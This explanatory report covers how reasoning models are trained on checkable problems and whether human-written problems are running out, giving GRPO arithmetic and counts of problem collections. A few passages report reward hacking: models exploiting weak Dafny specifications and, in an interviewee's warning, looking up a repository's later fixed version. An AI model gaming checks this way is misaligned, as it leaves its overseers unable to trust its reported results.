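# The supply of hard, checkable problems written by people: its size, its cost and whether it is running out

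## What a checkable problem is and why training uses problems up

A checkable problem is one whose solution a program can mark right or wrong, by comparing the answer with a known one, running tests or checking a formal proof. AI labs use such problems to train reasoning models, which are language models that work through a question at length before answering. People wrote much of the supply for competitions, textbooks and online forums, and labs now pay experts to write more. A model that already solves a problem every time learns almost nothing from solving it again, so continued training requires problems that the model still sometimes gets wrong.

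Training uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a problem several times, a checker marks each attempt, and an update makes attempts like the accepted ones more likely. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people at AI labs and at startups that build training tasks, trace the current wave of this training to OpenAI's o1, which learned from mathematics and coding problems with verifiable answers. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) credits Tülu 3 with a practical open recipe for the method and DeepSeek-R1 with showing that it substantially improves reasoning at large scale. The problems now seem to matter more than the details of the algorithm. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) introduces no new training algorithm and attributes essentially all of its gains to the scale, variety and checkability of its (largely machine-made) tasks and environments.

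### Three kinds of checker

The simplest checkable problems have a number as the answer. The larger solution of x² − 3x + 1 = 0, for example, is (3 + √5)/2, but a student could also write it as 1.5 + √1.25, which a program that compares text would mark wrong. *DAPO* (2025), an openly released training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, avoided this difficulty by having a language model rewrite such questions. The new version asks for a + b + c when the solution has the form (a + √b)/c, so the checker only has to look for the integer 10. However, a faulty derivation that happens to end in 10 also passes.

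For programs, the checker is a set of tests. Barber and Denain describe a task in which the prompt asks the model to fix a bug in a code repository, frozen at a moment when some tests fail, and the grader runs the tests. The DeepSeek team built tasks of this kind for *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), keeping a repository only if the known human fix made at least one failing test pass and broke none of the others. Tests cover only some inputs, and models find ways around them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees warned that a model may look up later versions of the repository, which already contain the fix.

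A formal proof leaves the least room for argument. In Lean, a programming language that doubles as a proof checker, a problem is a theorem statement such as

`theorem even_sum (n : ℕ) : Even (n ^ 2 + n)`

which states that n² + n is even for every natural number n. The model has to supply the proof. As Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, puts it, a proof either compiles or it does not, with no partial credit. What can still go wrong is the statement. Tan trained models in Dafny, a language in which programs carry their own formal specifications, and saw the rate of verified solutions climb from 2.2% to 58.1%. Some of that climb came from models exploiting specifications too weak to pin down the intended program. Once Tan had filtered out the vulnerable tasks, a revised training set-up raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

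### One training step

Most of the work discussed here uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. It was still in use in August 2026, when the developers of *Motif 3* (2026), a 314-billion-parameter model, trained six of their seven specialist models with it. One step on one problem goes as follows. The model makes a group of K attempts. The checker gives each attempt a score r of 1 or 0. The trainer then computes for each attempt

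A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

and changes the model's weights so that attempts with a positive A become more likely and those with a negative A less likely.

If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct attempt gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, it gets +2.65. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) sets out the general rule that a correct attempt's weight is √(wrong ÷ correct), where "wrong" and "correct" are the numbers of wrong and correct attempts in its group. A rare correct attempt therefore counts heavily, even if it was a lucky guess.

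If all eight attempts are wrong, the mean is 0, every score equals the mean, and the standard deviation is 0, so calculating A means dividing 0 by 0. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that standard implementations set A to zero in this case, and the problem then contributes nothing to the update. The same happens when all eight attempts are correct, because the method learns only from the difference between attempts that worked and attempts that failed.

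*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives an exact formula for the size of the update. If k of K attempts are correct, it is √(k(K − k))/K multiplied by a term for how the correct attempts differ from the wrong ones. With eight attempts, the first factor is 0.5 when four are correct, 0.33 when one is correct, and zero when all are correct or all are wrong. One popular variant omits the division by the standard deviation, which changes the other values but still gives zero when all attempts have the same result.

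So a problem teaches a model nothing by this route if its pass rate, the share of that model's attempts that are correct, is exactly 0 or 1. Some other methods compare attempts with a fixed reference instead of the group mean, and a trainer can also show the model a worked solution. In *MAG* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate live websites, the model never solved most of the tasks, and ten plain GRPO runs with varied rewards and curricula brought no sustained gain. Training then used recorded successes from a stronger model as worked solutions.

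### The chance of a mixed group

Between the two extremes, chance decides whether a particular group contains both right and wrong attempts. If the pass rate is p and the attempts are independent, all K are correct with probability p^K and all K are wrong with probability (1 − p)^K. The probability of a mixed group is what remains:

1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K

If a model has a 0.5 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, a group of eight attempts has about a 0.99 chance of including both successes and failures. If the chance per attempt is 0.02, the group's chance is only 0.15, so more than five groups in six are wasted. Raising the number of attempts to 64 lifts the group's chance to 0.73 but takes eight times as much computation.

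| Pass rate p | K = 8 | K = 16 | K = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.70 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.73 |

The share of mixed groups peaks at a pass rate of one half but changes little over a wide range on either side. *Follow the Mixed Groups* (Duncun, Ellison and colleagues, 2026) points out that with eight attempts, at least half of all groups are mixed for any pass rate between about 0.08 and 0.92. The signal collapses only when the pass rate is close to 0 or 1. More attempts lower the bottom of that range, so a lab with more computing power can use harder problems from the same list. But at a pass rate of one in a thousand, even 64 attempts produce a mixed group only 6% of the time.

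### The difficulty that builders aim for

People who build training tasks for a living have settled on a range of pass rates whose lower end fits this arithmetic. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a minimum pass rate of 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A task that no attempt solves may be impossible rather than just hard, and one founder would accept such a task only if a second human expert had solved it blind. DeepSeek's team similarly kept only the synthetic agent tasks for V3.2 that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts.

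At the upper end, one interviewee suggested discarding a task once its pass rate reaches around 70%. The formula does not require this, since at 70% a group of eight attempts still contains both passes and failures 94% of the time. The reason is probably that the same attempts would do more good on a harder task. *QUBRIC* (2026), which used tasks that a model grades against a written rubric, chose a lower range and kept tasks with pass rates of 20–50%. When the range was lowered further to 10–30%, the training set shrank from roughly 8,000 examples to 3,500 and the results got worse. The paper concluded that having some filter matters much more than the exact range.

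Measuring the pass rate also takes computing power, and measuring it with too few attempts discards good problems. The Motif 3 team made four to eight attempts at each problem before training and dropped the ones that the model never solved. A problem with a true pass rate of 2% would be dropped 85% of the time with eight attempts, 27% of the time with 64 and 8% of the time with 128. Two labs that start with the same collection and model could therefore end up with quite different numbers of usable hard problems if they make different numbers of attempts.

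### How a run uses up its problems

Training raises pass rates, so more problems reach the point where every attempt succeeds and they stop being useful. The DAPO team saw the share of such problems keep rising as training went on. They responded by drawing more problems until each batch held only those with both successful and failed attempts. This keeps the updates strong but uses up the list faster. Each step used 512 problems with 16 attempts per problem, and the list held about 17,000 problems, so even without discards one pass would take only about 33 steps. A run can reuse the list, but more of the problems are already solved on each pass.

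Bay and Yearick simulated this process to its end with 6,000 problems, each reduced to a single adjustable pass rate, and the fraction of unanimous groups climbed towards one. In their simulation, progress on one problem has no effect on any other, but a real language model carries skills across problems. This transfer uses up easy problems before the model has attempted them, and it brings problems that were too hard at the start within reach. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the mix to include some tasks with a 0% pass rate because they become learnable after some training.

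### Why self-play does not run dry

Programs that learn Go or chess by playing against themselves do not face this shortage. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017 without any human games. Because it played against itself, its opponent improved whenever it did, and the two were equally strong at every stage. A player wins about half the time against an equal opponent at any skill level, and mixed results are most likely when the pass rate is one half. The rules determine who won, and nobody has to write new problems.

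The difficulty of a list of olympiad problems is fixed. A lab can choose from the list more carefully as its model improves, but this adds no new problems. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026), for example, screened the unused part of its question set again during training, with newer versions of the model. Mathematics has no shortage of true statements, and Lean could check proofs of them indefinitely. But a fixed list, unlike an opponent in self-play, doesn't supply new problems that get harder as the learner improves. Machine-made problems are an attempt to build a source that does.

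### Stock, flow and informative share

Whether human-written problems are running out depends partly on their stock and flow. The stock is the number of checkable problems that exist at a given date. Before filtering, this count includes repeats, problems with wrong answer keys, and problems that the model has already been trained on with their solutions. The flow is the number of new problems that people write in a year. Part of the flow hardly responds to demand. For example, the International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems a year, regardless of how many AI labs want. But labs can increase the flow by paying people to write more problems.

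The informative share is the fraction of problems in the stock that a particular model can still learn from. *SCOPE-RL* defines it, in effect, as the fraction of problems whose group of attempts varies in score. When attempts are marked only right or wrong, this is the mixed-group formula averaged over the whole collection. Bay and Yearick calculated it for Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 competition and textbook problems, from 64 recorded attempts at each problem by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. With groups of eight attempts, 56% of the problems, or about 121,000, would give a signal on a single pass. With groups of 64, 83% would, or about 179,000, but the number of attempts rises from 1.7 million to 13.8 million.

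Another 11.2% of the collection was solved either never or always in the recorded attempts, and Bay and Yearick count these problems as giving no training signal at any group size. That is a little too strict, because a problem with 64 failures could still have a pass rate of 1 in 1,000 rather than zero. A larger caution is that far more of Big-Math would be trivial for a stronger model, so its informative share would have to be measured again.

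The stock can therefore grow while the number of informative problems shrinks. In an invented example, a stock of one million problems grows by 100,000 in a year, while the informative share falls from 50% to 30% because a new model replaces an old one. The stock is then 1.1 million, but the number of informative problems has dropped from 500,000 to 330,000. To keep it at 500,000, people would have had to write about 670,000 new problems that year, or fewer if they aimed them at the difficulty where the new model still fails.

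## Three views on whether the supply is a ceiling

People who study or build training data disagree about how much it matters that problems become too easy for models. Some think good problems are scarce and that the scarcity already holds models back. Others think labs can have as many as they are willing to pay for and organise. Still others expect machines to write most of the problems, or expect models to stop needing such problems. These views overlap, and several papers begin by describing a shortage and then propose an automated method meant to end it.

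### The case that supply is a bottleneck

In *Big-Math* (February 2025), Albalak, Phung and colleagues called the lack of high-quality datasets for reinforcement learning a "significant bottleneck" in research on reasoning. They wrote that researchers had to choose between human-written collections that were good but small, such as GSM8K with its roughly 8,000 school problems, and large collections of doubtful quality. They also counted a problem as good only if it had a single closed-form answer that a model could not easily guess. This rules out proofs and multiple-choice questions, so a thick textbook may contain very few usable problems.

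He, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepMath-103K*, were more worried about where the problems come from. They observed that most open collections filter and recombine the same well-formatted sources, such as the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, so a new dataset often adds no new problems. The five collections they compared, assembled independently by different teams, covered very similar ground. He and colleagues wrote of the "eventual exhaustion" of these common sources and instead converted discussions from Math StackExchange, an informal mathematics forum, into questions with answers. Their dataset shows that unused material remained in 2025, though extracting it took much more work.

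*MathSmith* (Zhan, Lai and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest claim, that the scarcity of hard, high-quality problems limits the upper bound of model performance. In its experiments, models did better on competition benchmarks, by 9.8% to 18.1% in relative terms, after learning from a stronger model's solutions to newly generated hard problems. This shows that extra hard problems are valuable, but it is weaker evidence that progress stops without them.

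Training runs that stall are more direct evidence. *Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, January 2026) examined a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already trained for over 20,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 problems. The model still gave a mix of right and wrong answers on only about a quarter of them. A stronger model, with 4 billion parameters, stopped improving after 300 steps of the same training recipe, whereas an earlier 1.5-billion-parameter model had kept improving for more than 2,000. If that pattern holds at larger sizes, better models exhaust a given collection of problems sooner, and a shortage would hurt frontier labs most.

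Lu, Kumar and colleagues (October 2026), in *MagicBeanStalk*, found a similar pattern with gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open-weight model from OpenAI. They pooled about 78,000 openly available mathematics problems and had the model attempt each one eight times. Roughly 88% of the problems gave no signal. The model never solved 6.3% of the collection, so the rest of the problems that gave no signal, more than four-fifths of the collection, were too easy. They also wrote that good human-written problems are becoming harder to find as the internet's supply runs out.

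Outside mathematics, the worry is that the supply never existed. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, January 2026), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes reinforcement learning as the critical path to further capabilities. Pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text, could draw on the whole internet. Kourabi and Patel say that reinforcement learning has no equivalent yet and that people must build most tasks from scratch. The essay *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* adds that a typical benchmark for agents holds a few dozen to a few hundred hand-written tasks, which is enough to measure a model but far too few to train one. Its author doubts that people can write thousands more for every domain.

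Barber and Denain, writing around the start of 2026, call the creation of tasks and environments (the simulated software or websites in which a model works) a key bottleneck for scaling capabilities. They reason that more computing power is largely wasted without varied, high-quality tasks to use it on, and they cite Kevin Lu's argument that scaling up environments is one of the main challenges for continued AI progress. But their interviewees did not describe a shortage of experts. One founder told them that "finding the experts isn't that hard" and that the hard part is managing them and checking their work. Another interviewee worried about contractors who take the money and have a language model write the task. A third said the only limit on the company's revenue was the difficulty of making more tasks of the required quality.

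Mathematics may be the exception. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that mathematics tasks are comparatively easy to make, that what models learn from them transfers less well to other work, and that demand for them might be shrinking. If so, open mathematics collections could run out without slowing the labs much, because the labs would have the most trouble getting tasks for software and office work.

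### The case that supply is a matter of price and organisation

If the trouble lies in recruiting, managing and checking, a richer buyer might be able to solve it. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (August 2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, make the best-known argument of this kind. They write for Mechanize, a company that sells such tasks to AI labs, and their essay ends with a job advertisement for people to build them. Mechanize profits if labs believe the conclusion, so the premises need inspecting one at a time. Set out in order, with the last step left partly unspoken in the original, the argument runs:

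1. Computing power and tasks are complements. Each is worth more when a lab has plenty of the other, so a lab that saves heavily on one wastes much of its spending on the other.
2. At a fixed budget, a lab that buys more tasks gets worse ones. They are less varied, and the training signal from each is weaker.
3. The computing cost of training on one task is rising fast, because attempts are getting longer, each task takes many attempts, and labs use the same task in several runs.
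4. Labs will therefore pay far more per task, roughly in proportion to what they spend on computing for it.
5. Higher pay will draw in experts who work on tasks full time, and they will write the hard tasks that the labs need.

An invented example shows how the first three premises lead to the fourth. Suppose a cheap task costs $100, a careful one costs $500, and a model learns twice as much from the careful one. If the computing for attempts at each task costs $100, the cheap task delivers one unit of learning for $200, while the careful task delivers two units for $600, or $300 each. If the computing costs $1,000, the cheap task delivers its unit for $1,100, while the careful one delivers two for $1,500, or $750 each. The careful task becomes the better buy when computing costs more than $300 per task.

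Erdil and colleagues predicted that within about a year labs would spend a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models, a deadline that passed in August 2026. They also expected labs to turn away from tasks generated by programs or written by crowds of low-paid contractors. Labs would instead use specialists who spend months learning a subject and then write tasks individually, such as debugging a complex distributed system under realistic load or running a mock online shop.

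A few weeks later, Ryan Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research and has no tasks to sell, reached a similar view of spending in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (September 2025). Greenblatt thought it reasonable for a lab to spend about as much on building an environment as on the computing for training in it, to within a factor of ten or so. A twentieth of what a large AI company spends could come to $1 billion, enough for 100,000 environments at $10,000 each. Greenblatt also expected the methods for making environments to improve, so that each dollar would buy more over time.

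Greenblatt was arguing mainly against people who expected a sudden jump in capabilities once labs bought good environments. He thought the labs had been buying better ones all along, and that the gains were already part of the steady trend. The same reasoning counts against a sudden stop. A company that is always short of good tasks, and always working to get more, may progress smoothly for years while its staff describe the shortage as their biggest problem. Still, Greenblatt expected a build-up that relies on large amounts of human labour to take time, and he allowed that progress could peter out.

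The weak step in the Mechanize argument is the last one, because paying more per task does not necessarily mean getting more tasks. If a lab's total spending on tasks and the price of each task both rise fivefold, the lab gets the same number of tasks as before. The extra spending then relieves a shortage only if models learn correspondingly more from each task, perhaps because the tasks are long and combine many skills. The tasks also have to be correct, and the interviews suggest that companies find checking the hardest part to expand. However, Barber and Denain note that spending on environments remains a small fraction of spending on computing. Labs could therefore pay for much more checking before the cost became a reason to stop.

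### The case that human-written problems matter less and less

Instead of buying more problems, a lab can use each one several times, have a machine vary it, or let programs and models produce new ones. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLVE* that collecting problems one by one does not scale. They wrote 400 small programs that each produce endless problems of one type and check the answers. One program gives the model a list of numbers to sort. Another picks a function f, differentiates it and gives the model the derivative to recover f from, so the program has the answer without integrating.

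Each program also has a difficulty setting, such as the length of the list. Training starts at the easiest level, and the program adds a harder level whenever the model gets at least 90% of its attempts right at the current hardest one. There is no top level, so the difficulty rises as the model improves, as in self-play. Zeng and colleagues tried this method on the same stalled 1.5-billion-parameter model that *Golden Goose* examined. Its average score on six reasoning benchmarks rose by 3.37 percentage points, compared with 0.49 points when it kept training on its old problems with more than three times the computing power.

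People still wrote the 400 programs. Zeng and colleagues expect this "environment engineering" to become as basic to the field as preparing data is now, so people would write generators of problems rather than the problems themselves. Mechanize's founders, Erdil and colleagues, expect generated tasks to be too uniform and to give too weak a signal to justify the computing they use. But in *RLVE*, Zeng and colleagues found that adding more types of environment kept improving performance on types that the model had never trained on. Both could be right at different scales, since a 1.5-billion-parameter model may have plenty to learn from puzzles that would teach a frontier model little.

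*Golden Goose* uses a larger source, text that contains good reasoning but no answer that a program can check. Lu, Acuna and colleagues had a language model remove several important steps from a passage, such as part of a chemistry textbook or a proof from a forum, and write plausible but wrong replacements. The model in training then had to pick the original steps from a list, and a program checked whether it chose the right letter. The paper's title describes the tasks as "unlimited", and the method produced over 700,000. On about 70% of those, the stalled small model was right in some attempts and wrong in others.

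That percentage is less impressive than it looks because models can guess the answers to multiple-choice questions, which is why *Big-Math* excluded them. A model picking at random from nine options, the format *Golden Goose* favoured, would be right one time in nine. Over 16 attempts at a question, it would produce a mixture of right and wrong answers about 85% of the time. The training results are better evidence. After the 4-billion-parameter model had stalled, adding the new tasks raised its average score by 2.27 percentage points, while more training on the old problems lowered it by 0.79.

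Simply asking a strong model for variations on existing problems seems to achieve little. The *MagicBeanStalk* team tried this with hard problems and got results no better than training on the originals, in part because many variations were shallow. Their own method takes more steps:

- A strong model breaks a hard problem into simpler subproblems, and those into simpler ones still.
- The strong model writes new and harder versions of the smallest pieces, then combines them step by step into a new full-sized problem.
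- The problem stays in the training set only if the model in training solves it in some of eight attempts but not all, with at least one complete solution inside the length limit.

Training on these problems raised gpt-oss-120b's average score on eight mathematics benchmarks by 8.6 points, compared with 1.1 points for training on the whole 78,000-problem collection. In finance, Lu, Kumar and colleagues expanded 340 expert-written problems into over 14,000. Experts still write the seed problems in this scheme, but only a few hundred are needed, so a lab could pay a very high price for each seed and still pay little for each problem it trains on.

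*CUA-Gym* (May 2026) describes generating tasks for computer-using agents as "not yet a saturating regime". It cites earlier work on software and command-line tasks in which performance kept rising with the logarithm of the number of generated tasks, up to tens of thousands, so each doubling added about the same gain. Repeated doubling would soon become unaffordable unless machines wrote the tasks. The gains of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from largely machine-made tasks are probably the best sign so far that the approach works outside small experiments.

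Zhan and colleagues belong here as well as among those who see a ceiling, because they think models should learn to write hard problems to relieve the shortage. Their method, MathSmith, draws random concepts from an online mathematics encyclopedia and asks a model to build a problem around them. It rewards the model when a stronger model reasons at length about the problem and still reaches the same answer across attempts. Requiring consistent answers is a sensible way to filter out nonsense, but it also discards problems that the stronger model cannot reliably solve.

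*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (September 2026) argues that self-generated data is unlimited as long as someone can trust it, so the real shortage is of trustworthy reward. Its main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after working through millions of problems that software had translated into formal language. Lean checked the proofs. On this account, mathematics is in a good position because its checker is nearly perfect, and writing more questions in law or medicine would not make up for the lack of one.

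A more radical group wants models to learn from the world and expects little from problem sets of any kind. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, wrote that in mathematics, coding and science "the knowledge extracted from human data is rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse, *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, April 2025). They take the shortage as a reason to change methods. Silver has since co-founded Ineffable Intelligence, a $5 billion company that aims to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems (Kahn, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, September 2026).

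This group also disagrees with the people who generate problems. Sutton and Khurram Javed, who founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, call synthetic data "a big mistake" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Thoughts on AI progress* (December 2025) that if models soon learn on the job as people do, there is no point in a supply chain of companies that build practice environments for web browsers and spreadsheets. That condition is far from certain, and labs have kept buying environments in the meantime.

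### The questions in dispute

The supply is a ceiling only if the usable stock is small compared with what training consumes, models outgrow it quickly, and money, reuse and generated problems cannot fill the gap. If any one of these conditions fails by a wide enough margin, the supply is not a ceiling. The disagreement is therefore about five questions.

- How large is the usable stock? The *Big-Math* and *DeepMath-103K* teams described open collections. Labs also hold private ones, so academic researchers could run short while the labs have plenty.
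- How fast do models outgrow it? The answer depends on how a lab trains as well as on the model. On a subset without the easiest problems, the *MagicBeanStalk* team let gpt-oss-120b write up to 64,000 tokens (word fragments) per attempt instead of 16,000, and the share of problems it never solved fell from 33.1% to 10.6%.
- Does money buy correct and hard problems at scale? Mechanize's argument requires it. Barber and Denain's interviewees agree that experts are available but doubt that checking grows as easily as hiring, and the harder a problem is, the fewer people can check it.
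- How far does reuse stretch? Erdil and colleagues assume that a lab uses each task about five times. Greenblatt also expects reuse across runs but thinks that environments eventually become obsolete.
- Do generated problems teach as much as human-written ones? *MathSmith* and *MagicBeanStalk* both rely on strong teacher models to solve the new problems, which a lab that is training the strongest model in the world may not have. The programs in *RLVE* and the proof checker behind AlphaProof need no such teacher, but they cover only work that a program can judge.

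## How many competition, forum, textbook and programming problems exist

The largest public collections add up to about two million problems written by people, before any filtering for usability. University textbooks supply nearly half of them, one mathematics forum about a quarter, and Chinese school exams about a seventh. Programming contests supply only about 50,000. The collections include problems copied from one another, so the number of distinct problems is lower. Contests add perhaps 5,000 new problems a year, too few to change the total much.

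### School and competition mathematics

Many open mathematics collections draw on NuminaMath, a 2024 compilation of roughly 860,000 problems, some of them machine-generated. Albalak and colleagues listed the size of each part of NuminaMath when they built Big-Math. The largest part, with 276,554 problems, came from Chinese school exams. Another 150,563 came from websites that collect olympiad problems, 30,192 from the Art of Problem Solving forum, and 4,070 from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) and the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

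Albalak and colleagues added four smaller sets that people had compiled more carefully. GSM8K contributed 7,473 school problems and MATH 12,000 competition problems. HARP has 4,780 short-answer problems from US national contests. Omni-MATH has 4,428 olympiad-level problems from 39 competition websites, and professional annotators checked the answers. With the larger sets, the total is 490,060 problems, excluding 153,314 machine-generated ones that Big-Math also started from. Chinese school exams make up 56% of the total.

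The olympiad part of NuminaMath is probably less selective than its name suggests. *FMC* (2025) gathered 6,980 official problems from 11 international and 42 national and regional olympiads, using a single archive covering 1959 to 2011. That is about 130 problems a year across all 53 contests. NuminaMath's olympiad part is more than twenty times as large. Later years and other countries explain some of the difference, but much of the rest must be easier rounds, training exercises and repeats. A lab whose model already solves school problems would care far more about the few thousand official olympiad problems than about the quarter of a million exam questions.

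### The Art of Problem Solving forums

The Art of Problem Solving is a website where students and coaches discuss contest mathematics. Counts of its problems depend mostly on how they are collected. NuminaMath includes about 30,000, taken only from posts with plenty of typeset mathematics and either a boxed answer or an end-of-proof mark. A later version, NuminaMath-1.5, includes 68,000 from the site.

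Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues (2025), in *AIMO-2 Winning Solution*, took nearly everything. Their team at NVIDIA was preparing for a contest in which models faced 50 unpublished problems at national-olympiad level (their entry solved 34). They downloaded every discussion except those in the middle-school section, which had not helped in early training experiments. A language model then did most of the sorting:

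- It read the opening post of each of 620,000 discussions and pulled out any problems it found. Most posts had one, but some had several and others none. This gave 580,000 problems.
- It removed multiple-choice questions, yes-or-no questions and problems that made no sense without missing context, leaving 550,000.
- It removed problems that closely resembled those in popular benchmarks, leaving 540,000.

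The team called the result OpenMathReasoning. The model found a final answer in the thread for 190,000 of its problems. Another 260,000 were originally proof problems, which the model converted into questions with a final answer. To give an invented example, "prove that the first n odd numbers add up to n²" would become "find the sum of the first n odd numbers". The model found no answer for the remaining 90,000.

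That leaves 350,000 problems, or 65% of the collection, without an answer from a person. For these, Moshkov and colleagues had two open reasoning models attempt each problem up to 32 times each and took the most common answer as correct. This works well when the models usually succeed, but the most common answer is more likely to be wrong on the hardest problems, which are the ones a stronger model would need. People therefore supplied both the question and the answer for about 190,000 of the 540,000 forum problems.

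Another team collected problems from the same forums at about the same time and published AoPS-Instruct, with 650,000 problems. The two collections cannot be added together, because they come largely from the same threads. Their counts differ by 110,000 mainly because the teams used different rules for extracting problems.

### Programming problems and their missing tests

Sites such as Codeforces and AtCoder run programming contests and judge the submitted programs automatically. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) collected 47,136 problems that originated on 13 such sites. The collection includes everything public on Codeforces and AtCoder up to September 2024, everything available on the Chinese site Luogu, and the contents of older datasets such as TACO, which had 25,400 problems from ten platforms. Other teams reached similar totals from overlapping sources. *rStar-Coder* (2025)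 started from 37,754 expert-written problems, while *PaCoRe* (2026) drew on about 29,000 from contest sources and 14,000 from recent open collections.

Counts for single sites fit this scale. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) found 3,011 free problems on LeetCode, a site popular for interview practice, with 720 of them rated hard. The AtCoder Beginner Contest had run 374 times by October 2024, according to *A Study on the Impact of Natural Language Differences in Prompts* (2026). Each contest has up to eight problems, so there were at most 2,992 in total. Codeforces has roughly 10,000 problems, judging by the size of one dataset that He, Choi and colleagues describe. As a rough check, the corpus behind *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) contains 8,833 Codeforces editorials, which explain how to solve the problems.

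The share of hard problems is larger here than in the mathematics collections. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) sorted the valid Codeforces problems in an older dataset, CodeContests, by topic and difficulty. The topic counts add up to 7,170 problems, assuming none is counted under two topics. Of these, 3,156 are rated above 1900, roughly the level of a strong regular contestant.

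A programming problem is only checkable if somebody has good tests for it, and the contest sites mostly keep theirs private. Codeforces does not publish its tests, and AtCoder has stopped publishing its own. *AetherCode* (2025) found that only a minority of the leading competitions release official tests. A lab could send its model's programs to the sites for judging, but He, Choi and colleagues found this far too slow for training.

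The team wrote new tests instead. This requires at least one correct human-written program to compute the right output for each input, and about 68% of the problems had one. A language model produced some small inputs directly, then wrote programs to generate large random inputs and inputs designed to make particular wrong or slow solutions fail. Up to eight human-written programs computed the outputs, and the team kept a set of tests when two of those programs agreed on more than 90% of the inputs. This produced tests for 26,600 problems, 56% of the starting number, at an average cost of $0.23 per problem.

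One AtCoder problem shows why small tests are not enough. It gives a list of up to 200,000 numbers and asks for the sum of the products of all pairs. A good solution uses the identity

sum over pairs = ½ × ((sum of the numbers)² − sum of their squares)

and goes through the list once. A program that multiplies every pair gets the same answer on a short list but takes too long on a full-length one. TACO's tests used short lists and accepted the slow program. The new tests rejected it.

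Even the improved tests are weak on hard problems. He, Choi and colleagues checked them against verdicts from the sites' own judges. On the hardest group of problems, only 18% of a small model's programs that passed TACO's tests were correct, compared with 56% of those that passed the improved tests. On the easiest problems, both sets of tests were right about 95% of the time.

The quality of the tests also affected training. The team trained two copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on the same 5,000 or so problems, one with TACO's tests and the other with the new tests. Before training, the model solved 38.5% of 105 held-out problems on a single attempt. Training with TACO's tests lowered this to 37.0%, and training with the new tests raised it to 39.4%, changes of only a problem or two. The gap was wider with ten attempts per problem, when the copy trained with TACO's tests solved 57.1%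 and the other solved 64.8%.

Other attempts to build a well-tested collection produced about the same number of problems. Together AI assembled 24,000 for a model called DeepCoder after finding that existing sets had flawed or missing tests, or were too easy. A project called Klear-CodeTest covered 28,000. So perhaps half of the roughly 50,000 public programming problems have tests that somebody considered good enough for training. Private collections may be better tested. *Scaling Data Difficulty* (2026) found more tests per problem in its privately collected sets than in the open ones.

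### Textbooks and science questions

The largest set of problems extracted from textbooks is TextbookReasoning, which Fan, Wang and Liu built from 12,800 university-level books (*MegaScience*, 2025). They split the books into 546,134 passages and had a language model look for questions with answers. It found 945,683 such questions, 59% of them in mathematics.

More than 60% of the passages in mathematics books contained a question with an answer, compared with under 10% in other subjects. A mathematics book gave 355 questions on average, a physics book 35 and a computer science book fewer than four. The 6,057 computer science books made up almost half of the library but gave only 22,212 questions. Scanning more books would add many mathematics questions but relatively few in most other fields.

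Most of the questions are also fairly simple. Fan and colleagues extracted them under two standards. The stricter one required several reasoning steps and a full solution in the book, and only 25,483 questions, or 2.7%, met it. The looser one required only a complete question and answer. Removing duplicates, faulty entries and overlaps with benchmarks cut the total to 651,840.

Many of these questions ask for an explanation, which a simple program cannot mark. *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the best indication of how many have short answers. The team pooled four public science collections, including MegaScience, and discarded 413,000 questions that a mid-sized model solved in all eight attempts. Just over a million remained. A fixed rule could check 461,000 of them, because the answer was a number,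 a formula or a multiple-choice letter. The other 545,000 needed a model to judge the answer.

The true share is probably below that 46%, because Chen and colleagues had already removed the open-ended mathematics questions, which were mostly proofs, and they counted multiple-choice questions as checkable. A model also wrote part of the pooled material, so 461,000 is not a count of human-written questions. If the same share held for the cleaned textbook collection, about 300,000 of its questions would have short checkable answers, but this is only a rough guide because the mix of subjects differs.

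Rewriting existing questions can increase the number of checkable problems. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company used StackExchange's physics, chemistry and biology forums, which have many expert-level questions but no answer keys. A model rewrote requests for explanations as questions with short answers, then extracted reference answers from the replies. For example, "Derive the moment of inertia of a uniform disk" became a question asking for the moment of inertia of a disk of mass M and radius R. As with the NVIDIA team's converted proofs, the number of checkable problems depends on how much rewriting one accepts. A rewritten question may also be easier, because the original asked for the reasoning as well as the answer.

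### Statements in Lean

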